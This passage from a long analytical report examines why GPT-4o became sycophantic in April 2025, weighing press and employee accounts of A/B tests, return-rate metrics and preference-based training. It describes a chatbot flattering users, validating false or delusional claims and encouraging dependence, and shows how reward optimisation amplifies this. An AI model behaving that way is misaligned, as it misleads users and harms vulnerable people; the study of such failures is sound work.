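- On 15 April OpenAI removed "mass manipulation" from the risks that its Preparedness Framework covers before deployment.

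These events are consistent with the company-goal claim, but they are only loosely linked to the April update. The superalignment team worked mostly on future systems, and nothing in the brief connects its closure with the missing sycophancy test. The change to the framework is more relevant, but OpenAI applied the framework's checks to potentially frontier models, so a revision of GPT-4o's personality might not have been covered under the old wording either.

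The brief's open questions are more useful than its chronology. They include who approved the update, what OpenAI's internal research had found about sycophancy before 25 April, how the update scored against earlier models on safety metrics, which testers or researchers had reported overly agreeable behaviour, and how the company responded to them. Others are how the company checked that its fixes had worked and whether it told users that they had received overly agreeable answers. Internal documents could answer most of these questions, and might show that someone had proposed a test and been refused. But because the question about metrics concerns safety, investigators would also have to request the return rates and other usage figures from the A/B test to check the claim about the release.

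Lambert wrote that a surprising number of respected people in his circles thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, rather than through negligence, and had withdrawn it only because of the reaction. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, also described the flattery as deliberate. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves*, he said ChatGPT's memory was originally meant to let users see and edit the profile it had built of them. People reacted badly even to fairly mild entries such as "has narcissistic tendencies", he said, so the developers hid the profiles and trained the model to be extremely sycophantic.

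According to Parakhin, the flattery was deliberate, but meant to avoid offending people. His account conflicts with Jang's statement that the sycophancy was unintentional. It is also weak evidence of OpenAI's motives because his career was at Microsoft.

### Designing a chatbot that people return to

Of the former staff, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI and left in the spring of 2024, about a year before the update, came closest to blaming engagement itself. Her evidence goes back to 2020, when OpenAI was selling access to its language model to other companies. One customer was Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, and many of its users fell in love with them.

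Krueger was alarmed that people were trusting the model while mentally vulnerable. She tested how it handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff argued over the matter in memos and on Slack. Krueger thought it risky to let Replika use the technology, while some colleagues replied that adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned adult content from products built on its models.

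Krueger told the Times that it was risky to train chatbots to engage people and "keep them coming back", and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her first-hand account of the earlier period is evidence against the idea that emotional dependence surprised OpenAI in 2025. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to bring people back, because the product that worried her in 2020 belonged to a customer and she left long before OpenAI chose the rewards for the April update.

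Hitzig could have known more, because she was on OpenAI's staff throughout the episode. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that she resigned on 9 February 2026 after two years as a researcher there, the same week OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her departure in a New York Times essay, which DT Next also published as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. She said she had helped shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, and had guided early safety policies.

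In the essay, she wrote that "it has been reported" that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, "likely by encouraging the model to be more flattering and sycophantic". The word "likely" marks the second part as an inference. She didn't say that she had seen such a target or worked on the April update. She may have known more and left it out because of confidentiality, but the passage as written repeats press reports, so counting her as a further witness for the training claim would mean counting those reports twice.

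Her main argument was that advertising revenue would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its stated principles later, though she expected its first ads to follow them and accepted that advertising can pay for wide access to AI. That is a plausible account of incentives in 2026, but it can't explain the sycophancy of April 2025, when ChatGPT had no ads.

A company can also select for return visits without training on them. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post from late 2025, explains that if a developer tries many changes and keeps only those that bring more users back, its models will gradually acquire whatever traits have that effect, including flattery. As in evolution, nobody has to intend the result. But the post also gives a reason to doubt that A/B tests explain much of how models had behaved up to then. Accepting or rejecting an update conveys only one bit of information,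 far less than a model learns in training.

One bit of information can matter if the candidates differ enough. Suppose a developer has five versions that vary at random in how much they flatter, and users return most often to the most flattering one. If flattery follows a normal distribution, that version will be about 1.2 standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. The test would have made the released model noticeably worse, but only by selecting among versions that training had already produced.

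All this assumes that flattery keeps people coming back. Hullman took it for granted that a chatbot has to be pleasant enough for people to return, and that people are susceptible to flattery. But Mowshowitz thought that sycophancy made the product less useful and that OpenAI had a strong commercial incentive to get rid of it. Both could be right if users enjoyed the praise for a week but tired of it after a month. A short A/B test would then measure the initial benefit but end before users tired of the praise.

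Lambert rejected the engagement explanation. He called the episode a simple error of training and evaluation, and thought OpenAI's culture was closer to giving users valuable answers than to "engagement farming". He granted that competition created pressure to retain users. But he had talked to leading people who train model behaviour at several AI companies, and he reported that retention "isn't remotely on their radar" and that they were busy with more immediate problems, such as how permissive a model should be on sensitive topics.

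This is useful evidence against the training claim, because the people Lambert spoke to do the kind of work where a reward for return visits would have to appear. It is much weaker evidence against the release claim, because the people who train a model's behaviour may not be the ones who read the A/B results and decide what to ship.

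## Employee accounts of the decision to release the update

For their November 2025 New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives, safety engineers and researchers. Some had been working to make ChatGPT safer and spoke with the company's approval. Others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The interviewees included people closer to the release than Lambert's contacts, who worked on training, and OpenAI's other critics, most of whom had left the company or never worked there.

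The figure of 40 is for the whole article, which covers 2020 to the autumn of 2025. The reporters cite four employees for one point about the release, three for another and one person for a third, but they cite nobody for the most important sentence.

### How OpenAI chose HH

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. He joined OpenAI in 2022, after working at Dropbox and Instacart, to help it develop products that made money. He told the reporters on the record that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. "This was controversial at the time," he said. Until then OpenAI had cared whether its demonstrations impressed people, and some colleagues asked why usage would matter.

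Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that by April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. They don't attribute this to anyone, but it fits what Turley told them. It also makes it likely that the "usage patterns" in OpenAI's postmortem included return visits.

Engineers built many new versions of GPT-4o for the April update, with slightly different recipes for improving its science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave them to some users in A/B tests. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

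This is the most direct evidence that return rates played a part in the release, and it is fairly good. OpenAI had already confirmed that it measured usage in these tests and that the results for the April update were favourable. But the article gives no figures, and it doesn't make clear whether the four had seen the results themselves or heard about them from colleagues.

HH then went to the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a "vibe check". A team member told the reporters that the team had said HH felt off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the model was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

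The team's objection deserves some weight because its members had no general dislike of warmth. Over the years, they had helped change ChatGPT from cautious and robotic to warm and empathetic. One of the faults, ending every answer with another offer or question, could also have directly improved the test results, because it tends to draw more messages whether or not the extra conversation helps the user.

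The reporters write, "When decision time came, performance metrics won out over vibes." This is their own summary of what their sources told them, and a reasonable one, but "performance metrics" could mean the return rate, the preference results, the evaluation scores or all three.

### Comparison with the May postmortem

OpenAI published its long postmortem almost seven months before the Times article, and the employees' account follows it closely on most points.

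| | OpenAI, May 2025 | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | OpenAI combined separately tested changes into a single model | Engineers built many versions, and a handful reached A/B tests |
| Users' reaction | The small group who tried the model seemed to like it | Users preferred HH and were more likely to return daily |
| Experts' reaction | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off | Model Behavior said HH felt off |
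| Sycophancy | Hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it | Model Behavior created a Slack channel to discuss it |
| Decision | OpenAI launched because of positive signals from users | Performance metrics won out over vibes |

In both accounts, good results with users outweighed the doubts of people whose job was to judge the model's behaviour. The employees therefore confirm what OpenAI had already admitted.

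The two descriptions differ over candidates but are compatible, since each of several candidates could itself have been a combination of changes. If OpenAI had only one model to test, it could use the A/B results to decide whether to release that model, but with several it could also use them to choose which one to consider releasing. That choice gives user signals more influence, since picking one of five models conveys about 2.3 bits of information, while a yes-or-no decision conveys one.

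If HH felt off, the Model Behavior team could also have tried the runner-up from the A/B tests. The other candidates had scored well on intelligence and safety too, and the runner-up might have had most of the same gains with less flattery. Neither account mentions whether anyone suggested this. OpenAI described its decision as a choice between launching the update and withholding it.

The accounts may also differ on the order of events. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put the vibe check after the A/B test, whereas OpenAI's description of its process listed hands-on testing first but didn't say it always came first. If the reporters are right, the testers were objecting to a model that had already done well in the A/B test, and their complaint would have looked like a reason to delay a successful update. If the testers went first, OpenAI heard their doubts before it saw the A/B results, then either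 changed its mind because of the results or took them as confirmation of what it already wanted to do.

### Whether anyone flagged sycophancy

The accounts conflict on whether staff had identified the sycophancy before the release. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing", because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times about a Slack channel devoted to the problem. Overruling people who had only a vague feeling about the model would be an understandable mistake, but overruling people who had correctly identified the fault would be much worse.

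The date the team opened the channel matters, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't give it. They mention the channel after the testers' complaint and before the release, which suggests that it existed by 25 April, but it could be older. OpenAI says its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". In March, Altman and other executives received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked several lieutenants to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails put this new behaviour "on our radar".

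If the channel grew out of such earlier worries, it may have been about GPT-4o in general, and OpenAI's narrower statement about the hands-on testing of HH could be literally true. The company would still have known that its model tended to flatter when it decided to release a version that its experts disliked. If the team opened the channel while testing HH, OpenAI's statement is much harder to defend. If the team opened it only after the launch, when complaints were coming in, the channel has no bearing on the decision. OpenAI could easily settle the matter by checking the channel's creation date, which Slack records.

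OpenAI's wording also allows both accounts to be true. "Flagged" could mean that nobody told the testers to look for sycophancy, or that no tester reported it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adopts the first reading and also claims that OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style. OpenAI wrote only that some testers were more concerned about these. Either way, a conversation in Slack might not count as part of the formal test. A tester could complain to colleagues that the model was a flatterer, then write "tone feels off" in the report to whoever made the decision.

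A complaint about tone is hard to separate from a complaint about sycophancy. An objection to "over-the-top language" is about style until someone asks whether the praise is true. The employees also spoke to reporters months later, when people inside and outside OpenAI were calling the episode the sycophancy incident, so they may have remembered their earlier unease as more precise than it was.

However, the testers already knew the term "sycophancy". OpenAI described them as model designers who had "internalized the Model Spec", and Fortune quoted a passage of the Spec warning that sycophancy "erodes trust". It would be odd if people who knew that document well noticed excessive validation and none of them thought of the term. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* also lists reducing sycophancy among the Model Behavior team's responsibilities, but it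 was published after the episode, which may have changed the team's work.

Most likely, some team members suspected flattery and discussed it among themselves, while the decision-makers heard a weaker, vaguer version of the concern. That would make OpenAI's sentence accurate about the formal test but misleading about what its staff knew. It would also mean that the company could have had more than "subjective flags" if it had asked the testers exactly what bothered them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries add that work on sycophancy evaluations had begun before the launch, so OpenAI's staff took the risk seriously enough to start building a test, but it was not ready in time.

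### What the return rate decided

A company can choose a model because users return to it more often, without training on return visits, but it is harder to tell whether the return rate decided a particular choice. In an invented example, OpenAI has three candidate models with equal scores on every evaluation. It gives each one to a group of users and also asks users to choose between the candidate's answers and the current version's.

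| Candidate | Users who return the next day | Choices won against the current version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50.0% | 52% |
| B | 50.3% | 54% |
| C | 51.0% | 57% |

If OpenAI chooses by return rate, it releases C. No reward signal measured return visits, so C's advantage could be an accidental result of how it was trained. For every million people who use ChatGPT on a given day, 10,000 more return the next day with C than with A.

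(Whether a lead of one percentage point means anything depends on the size of the test. With 10,000 users per candidate, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.7 points between two equally good candidates. With 100,000 it would produce about 0.2. OpenAI said only that it tests on a "small number" of users, which for a product with 500 million could still be a great many.)

If OpenAI ignored the return rate and chose by preference, it would still release C. The return rate also favored C, but one can't say that it decided the outcome in this example. OpenAI's choice would have revealed its priorities only if the measures had disagreed, with users preferring B's answers but returning more often to C. The four employees said that HH did better on both measures.

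The return rate could still have mattered at the next step, when OpenAI had to decide whether to overrule the Model Behavior team. If a manager were willing to ignore uneasy testers only when users both preferred a model and came back to it more, C would have been released with its return rate of 51.0% but held back at 50.0%. The return rate would then have determined whether C launched without affecting the ranking. None of the employees quoted in the Times explains what OpenAI would have done in such a case.

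The reported facts show that return rates favoured HH. People at OpenAI probably counted this in its favour, since the product team cared about return rates. The facts don't show that OpenAI would have chosen differently without this result.

Other outlets dropped this uncertainty when they summarised the investigation. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* said that OpenAI overruled the team when the A/B test "showed users kept coming back", but left out that users had also preferred HH's answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reported that OpenAI had "optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction rates", which sounds like the training claim. Hill and Valentino-DeVries invited such readings to some extent by writing that OpenAI "turned a dial" that made usage go up. But their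 evidence about HH concerns which version OpenAI selected, and these summaries don't add support for a stronger claim.

Two public replies from OpenAI neither confirm nor dispute the four employees' account of the A/B results. A company spokesperson told the reporters that its aim was "healthy engagement". The introduction to Galaxy Brain's interview with Hill, *When Chatbots Break Our Minds, With Kashmir Hill* (2025), relays OpenAI's statement that it takes the risks seriously and has "robust safeguards in place today".

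### Why the numbers won

Either a desire for growth or the company's history would explain why OpenAI trusted its metrics over its testers. On the OpenAI Podcast in July 2025, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, recalled that the night before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, asked the model ten tough questions and found only about five of the answers acceptable. OpenAI launched it anyway, and Turley said that by the fourth day the team thought it was going to change the world.

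Turley took this as a reminder of "how wrong we all are when it comes to AI" and of the need for frequent contact with reality. People who had learned that lesson would naturally give little weight to a few experts who found a model slightly off, particularly when users seemed happy. But OpenAI had discovered that the experts were too pessimistic by looking at how many people used ChatGPT (Turley first thought the dashboard must be broken). A company that learns this way to trust users over experts may find it hard to separate what users value from how much they use the product.

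Chen and Turley also thought of launches as reversible. Turley compared ChatGPT's updates to software, where a company can lower the stakes by pulling back whatever doesn't work, and Chen said that if OpenAI needed to revert something, "that's fine". On this view, overruling the testers carried little risk, because at worst OpenAI would have to withdraw the update after a few days, as it did.

A rollback, however, doesn't undo what people have already done on a model's advice, and it helps only to the extent that the previous version lacks the same fault. OpenAI went back to GG, which Altman's "last couple of" remark had also covered. The company has since been more willing to stop before a launch. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of a model that had become worse at being honest and asking permission, as Pearl reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed'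 on Safety* (2026).

### What the A/B test could not detect

OpenAI conceded in May that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show sycophancy in enough detail.

One weakness is that averages hide harm to small groups. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release in August 2025 and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures are from a later, less validating model, but they give an idea of the scale.

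Suppose OpenAI gives a new version to 100,000 people and leaves another 100,000 with the old one. At a rate of 0.07%, about 70 people in the second group would show signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the new version raises this by half, to 105. Even if all 35 additional people return the next day when they otherwise wouldn't have, the group's return rate rises by only 0.035 percentage points. This is far less than the variation expected by chance, and anyone who did notice that rise would have taken it for an improvement.

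Yet the test would have been large enough to reveal the harm if someone had looked for it. A gap as large as 105 cases against 70 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But in the spring of 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

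The test's length also limited what it could detect. If OpenAI compared HH with the March version, the test can't have lasted longer than the 29 days between the two releases, and it was probably much shorter. A person who gradually stopped seeing friends, or who acted on bad business advice and lost money the following year, would have appeared in the results as a satisfied user.

A new version can also benefit from novelty, if people enjoy the praise at first and later tire of it. The bias can also go the other way, because some people dislike any change at first. Companies can check for both effects by keeping a small group on the old version for several months, but that is difficult when they replace the model every few weeks.

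Turley's general defence of retention applies only partly to HH. He told the podcast that if a user comes back three months later, "that clearly means we did something right". No test that ended before the launch could have measured whether users came back to such a new version after three months. The four employees were talking about daily return, which is more sensitive to novelty and is a weaker measure of lasting value.

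Users in an A/B test also see only their own conversations. Someone whom ChatGPT calls brilliant may well believe it, or at least enjoy it. They would have to see other people's screenshots to discover that the model calls everyone brilliant. This may help explain why users in the test liked HH while OpenAI's most vocal users hated it within hours of the full release.

OpenAI already had some evidence that frequent use could be a bad sign. Its safety staff had worked with researchers at the MIT Media Lab to study how emotional use of ChatGPT affects people's wellbeing. They analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either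 way, a metric that treats every additional visit as a success will rate the model higher for some visits by people whose lives are getting worse.

The researchers published these findings in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released HH. They told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one idea from the study was to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break, but that they weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. Three employees said some people at the company considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI set the idea aside until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

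This is the closest the employees' accounts come to the evidence that the company-goal claim needs, because it connects a specific safety proposal from before April with hesitation about the product team. It is still ambiguous, since doubts about the study's methods would explain the delay without any growth target, and the reporters don't mention anyone rejecting the reminders because they would reduce usage. Break reminders also wouldn't have made HH less flattering, though a company that had taken the study's findings more seriously might have been slower to treat a higher daily return rate as good news.

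## Employee accounts of training on user preferences

The four employees who told the Times about HH's return rate were describing tests of finished models. In a Wall Street Journal article of December 2025, Schechner and colleagues reported on an earlier stage, training. People who had worked on GPT-4o told them that OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers. OpenAI did not mention this in either postmortem, where the only user signal it named as part of training was thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

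The omission matters because a thumbs reward added in April can't explain why the March version was already too flattering.

### How LUPO worked

Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers to the same message and asked which they preferred, and it did this millions of times a day. OpenAI then distilled the choices into a signal for training GPT-4o. (The Journal doesn't explain "local". It may mean that each choice is about one answer rather than a whole conversation.)

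One person quoted by Schechner and colleagues described this as "training a language model to copy the users", after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". That matches the standard two-stage procedure. The developer first trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a user would pick. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the chatbot's answers in place of the users.

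The usual formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(user picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The predicted chance that A is preferred is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A is one point ahead. Side-by-side choices suit this method well because they come in pairs, but thumbs data doesn't come in pairs, as Lambert pointed out.

LUPO also gave OpenAI far more information than it got from choosing which version to release. Each side-by-side choice conveys at most one bit, but users made millions every day, so training on them could shape GPT-4o's manner in much finer detail.

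### The win rate and LM Arena

OpenAI also judged its models using side-by-side comparisons, which fed into an internal metric called the "win rate", presumably the share of comparisons that one version won against another. Hill and Valentino-DeVries may have been reporting this metric when they wrote that users preferred HH's responses, though neither newspaper makes the connection.

LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public website that works in much the same way. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard. The Journal reported that GPT-4o reached the top with record scores when it launched in May 2024, and that OpenAI followed the site closely.

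In August 2024, a new version of GPT-4o took first place on a chatbot leaderboard, 17 points ahead of Google's best model, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of contests that don't end in a tie.

The Journal's sources said that prerelease versions of GPT-4o that were trained heavily on user signals had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. But one of them did far better than expected when OpenAI put it on LM Arena anonymously. The article doesn't date this trial. The August 2024 version fits the description, since it spent a week on the site as "anonymous-chatbot" and collected more than 11,000 votes. OpenAI told users at the time that it was "not a new frontier-class model".

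LMSYS, which ran the site, nevertheless announced a "notable improvement in technical domains", with a gain of more than 30 points in coding over the May version. That doesn't contradict the Journal, because LM Arena's coding score still comes from votes on coding prompts, and a model can win more of them by explaining its code better without solving harder problems.

The gap between votes and test scores also doesn't show that the model had learned to flatter. Most people ask ChatGPT for help with tasks like drafting an email rather than graduate-level science, and an answer can become clearer or better organised without changing the model's score on a reasoning test. Whether the model learned to flatter from LUPO depends on what people reward when they choose between two answers.

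### What side-by-side choices reward

Users tend to prefer cheerful answers. *Sentiment Control*, an analysis by Arena's staff, used a language model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But Arena cautioned that cheerful answers might be better in other ways too. A cheerful answer also isn't necessarily sycophantic, since it can still tell someone that their business plan will fail.

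Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured something closer to sycophancy in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They graded the answers in 12,759 examples from Chatbot Arena by how far each validated the user's claim. The preferred answer was more validating in 28.4% of cases, less validating in 19.8%, and equally validating in the rest. The gap was only 8.6 percentage points, and much of the preference for validation concerned claims that deserved it. They concluded that their results weaken the simple story that human preferences teach models to flatter.

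When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships, the gap on Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points, larger than the average. It was 3.4 points in a dataset where paid crowdworkers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In a third dataset, designed to capture diverse values across five countries, people slightly preferred the less validating answer. This fits Schulman's suggestion that the problem arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, although the datasets also differ in other respects.

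ChatGPT's users were in the same position as Chatbot Arena's voters, though the answers probably mattered more to them than to voters who had come to compare chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, the gap was 7.8 points for low-stakes claims and 16.3 points for high-stakes ones.

Even the weak average preference could produce a strong tendency to validate users. Leaving out ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time. By the formula above, a reward model that had learned only this would score validating answers 0.36 points higher. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which limits how far training goes to raise the score. If that penalty has strength *β* and the starting model validates the user half the time, the fully trained model will validate the user with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.36/*β*)).

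| Strength of the penalty (*β*) | Share of validating answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

With a penalty of 1, the model validates people exactly as often as they prefer it, but with a penalty of 0.1, it does so almost always. The table only illustrates the mechanism, because real answers differ in many ways at once, other rewards counteract this one, and OpenAI hasn't published its settings. Still, "max out the score" is the worrying half of the employee's description, because maximizing the score can turn a slight preference among users into a strong bias in the model.

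### The warnings and the "wow" bump

According to people who worked on GPT-4o, OpenAI employees had warned that overusing user signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept using the signals in the post-training of later updates because the model had been so popular with users.

The article doesn't say who gave the warnings, when, or what those people meant by "unsafe". The warnings were about overuse, so OpenAI may have thought it was heeding them by keeping the weight moderate. Still, this is better evidence for the company-goal claim than the delayed break reminders, because it connects a safety warning with a reason for going ahead anyway. That reason is ambiguous, though, which weakens the evidence. "Success with users" could mean growth, but it could also mean winning comparisons, which a company with no growth target might care about just as much.

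OpenAI's internal dashboards showed how much GPT-4o contributed to daily active users, and the company promoted the figures in town-hall meetings and on Slack. One person who had worked on the model told the Journal that the effect of user signals was "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump".

This account is one person's recollection and includes no figure. ChatGPT was growing quickly anyway, so a rising total wouldn't show that the training was responsible. The mention of statistical significance suggests that the person was thinking of a controlled comparison, such as an A/B test, which would be much better evidence. The article doesn't specify what OpenAI compared.

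### Training on preference is not training on return visits

Even if the bump was real and LUPO caused it, that wouldn't show that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to bring people back. Two people who pick the same answer in a side-by-side comparison contribute the same thing to the training, even if one returns every day and the other deletes the app.

The Journal's account therefore doesn't support the training claim in its strict sense. People might cite in the claim's favour the fact that usage rose after OpenAI changed how it trained the model. In the Journal's account, though, OpenAI optimised for user preference, and more frequent use was a result that it measured and welcomed.

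Press coverage tends to conflate training on user feedback with training for engagement. Tangermann's Futurism article *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* summarised the Journal's report as OpenAI "doubling down on user feedback to boost engagement". This is a reasonable guess about the company's motive, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the training rewarded engagement.

But engagement could have influenced the training indirectly. For example, OpenAI could have tried two recipes, one with a little LUPO and one with a lot, found that people used the second model more, and adopted that recipe for the next update. Return visits would then have determined the weight of a reward signal, even though no reward signal measured them. This would be the in-between case, like Meta's choice of the heart click.

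The reported facts come close to showing that OpenAI chose its training method for engagement. OpenAI tracked daily use, celebrated the increase, and kept LUPO, the method that had produced it. But Schechner and colleagues don't report that anyone kept LUPO because of daily use. They mention GPT-4o's "success with users" right after describing its LM Arena results, so the phrase may refer to those results. We would need an account from someone who helped set the weights to know which kind of success persuaded them.

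LUPO also makes the April A/B test less informative. The thumbs score was already not an independent check on the training. If OpenAI also trained HH on side-by-side choices, those weren't an independent check either, and usage patterns were the only one of the test's three measures that training hadn't directly targeted. A manager could sincerely have taken HH's higher return rate as independent proof that people valued the new model, and given it extra weight. Nobody has reported such reasoning, but it would make the release claim true without requiring anyone to put growth ahead of safety.

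### The March version

On 28 April, the teams that worked on ChatGPT met to find out what had gone wrong with HH. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This agrees with OpenAI's public explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the primary reward.

If the thumbs reward was new in April, GG, the March version, was trained without it, so the reward doesn't explain GG's sycophancy. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the Times counts GG among them. OpenAI still restored GG, because going back further would have lost the March update's gains in maths, science and coding.

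This conclusion may be too strong. Altman was writing casually on X and may have used "couple" loosely. OpenAI described the restored version as having "more balanced behavior", so GG may have been only mildly sycophantic. OpenAI may also have used thumbs data in some other form before making it a separate reward, in which case the data could have affected GG too. But if Altman was right about GG, the reward added in April was not the sole cause of the sycophancy.

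The fault may be older than GG. The emails about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT reached Altman and other executives in March. OpenAI released GG to paying users on 27 March, and free users were to get it over the following weeks, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils the enhanced GPT-4o model, offering several improvements for ChatGPT users* (2025). Most people who wrote in March must therefore have been talking to the January version or an earlier one. The dates suggest that something was wrong before either of the updates Altman was probably thinking of, although a chatbot that claims to explain the mysteries of the universe isn't necessarily a flatterer, and a fast-growing product will attract more strange emails whatever its personality.

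LUPO is a good candidate for the older cause. OpenAI was using it before April and kept using it in successive updates, and user choices like those it learned from can favour validation where users most need correction. GG also did well at what LUPO trains for. On the day of GG's release, Willison (2025) noted that it had entered LM Arena in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5. But better coding could also have earned those votes, and nobody has disclosed how heavily OpenAI trained GG on users' choices.

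LUPO would also explain why OpenAI called the thumbs reward "additional" in the long postmortem. On this reading, the April update added a second measure of user approval to an existing one, and a model that was somewhat too flattering became absurdly so. But OpenAI said its primary reward had been holding sycophancy in check, which is hard to believe if users' choices made up most of that reward.

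OpenAI could test this by running the same sycophancy evaluation on every version of GPT-4o since May 2024 and comparing the scores with how heavily each version's training weighted users' choices. If flattery rose with that weight before April, LUPO would become the most likely cause. If flattery appeared suddenly in one update, OpenAI would have to look at what else had changed in that update, such as the example answers the model learned to imitate.

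### OpenAI's reply

The Journal's article includes no denial from OpenAI that it used LUPO or that staff had warned about user signals. It reports that OpenAI declared a "code orange" over the sycophancy in the spring and devoted more resources to the problem. The company said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence on future models. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with "expert review, multiple safety systems, and extensive testing" so that ChatGPT can be warm without being overly agreeable.

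The reply implies that the weight given to user feedback had been a problem, as the war room also found. It does not say how much OpenAI reduced that weight, or whether the reduction covered side-by-side choices or only thumbs data. By the time the article appeared, Altman had ordered staff to make better use of user signals.

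## What OpenAI has said and done about return rates since

By the time Altman told staff to make better use of user signals, OpenAI had spent months explaining in public why it also counts return visits. It argues that return visits are a good sign because people come back to a product that helps them. If that is right, choosing the version with more return visits in an A/B test usually means choosing the more useful one, and HH was an unlucky exception.

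Since April 2025, OpenAI has also had to choose several times between a less flattering ChatGPT and one that some users liked better. Those choices are evidence about its priorities, though some involved little sacrifice.

### The case for counting return visits

In its August 2025 post on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about how much time users spend than about whether they leave having done what they came for. It said it pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". It also said that less time in the product is often a sign of success, for instance when ChatGPT books a doctor's appointment while the user does something else.

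Turley, who worked on that post, was blunter that week in *Nick Turley*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast. The host mentioned reports that about 90% of users were still active after one month and 80% after six. Turley wouldn't confirm the figures, but said that retention "is actually the thing we look at" and that OpenAI doesn't care at all how long people spend in the product. In November, Hannah Wong, the spokesperson who described the company's aim as "healthy engagement", gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries almost the same sentence about return visits as the August post, so this is evidently the company's settled position.

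Turley supports it mainly by pointing to OpenAI's business model. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Heath asked him how OpenAI balances its own goals against the way people use ChatGPT. He replied that the product is free and people who like it subscribe, so the company gains nothing by maximising their time. This is a decent argument about time spent, because a subscriber who chats for three hours pays the same as one who chats for ten minutes but uses more computing power.

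The argument is much weaker for return visits. A subscription business depends on renewals, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may renew as reliably as someone who benefits from it. Turley likes to quote the saying "show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome". By that logic, a subscription company will try hard to keep people coming back, whether they return for good reasons or bad.

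### When a return visit shows benefit

A return visit is good evidence of benefit if users can tell whether the last answer worked, could easily have gone elsewhere, and have a need that would exist without the product. Someone whose spreadsheet formula fails finds out within a minute and can try a rival chatbot. If that person still uses ChatGPT three months later, it is probably helping. Turley's examples, such as a dreaded email or a data analysis he didn't know how to do in Excel, are mostly of this kind.

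Flattery breaks the first condition because a person who asks whether a business plan is any good may not find out for a year, and until then the praise is pleasant whether or not it is true. Dependence breaks the last because the product helps create the need that brings the person back. Turley told Heath that he sees users calling ChatGPT their "only and best friend" as a side effect, not something he wanted to build. But someone with no other friend probably opens ChatGPT every day, and would count as a success when measured by return rate.

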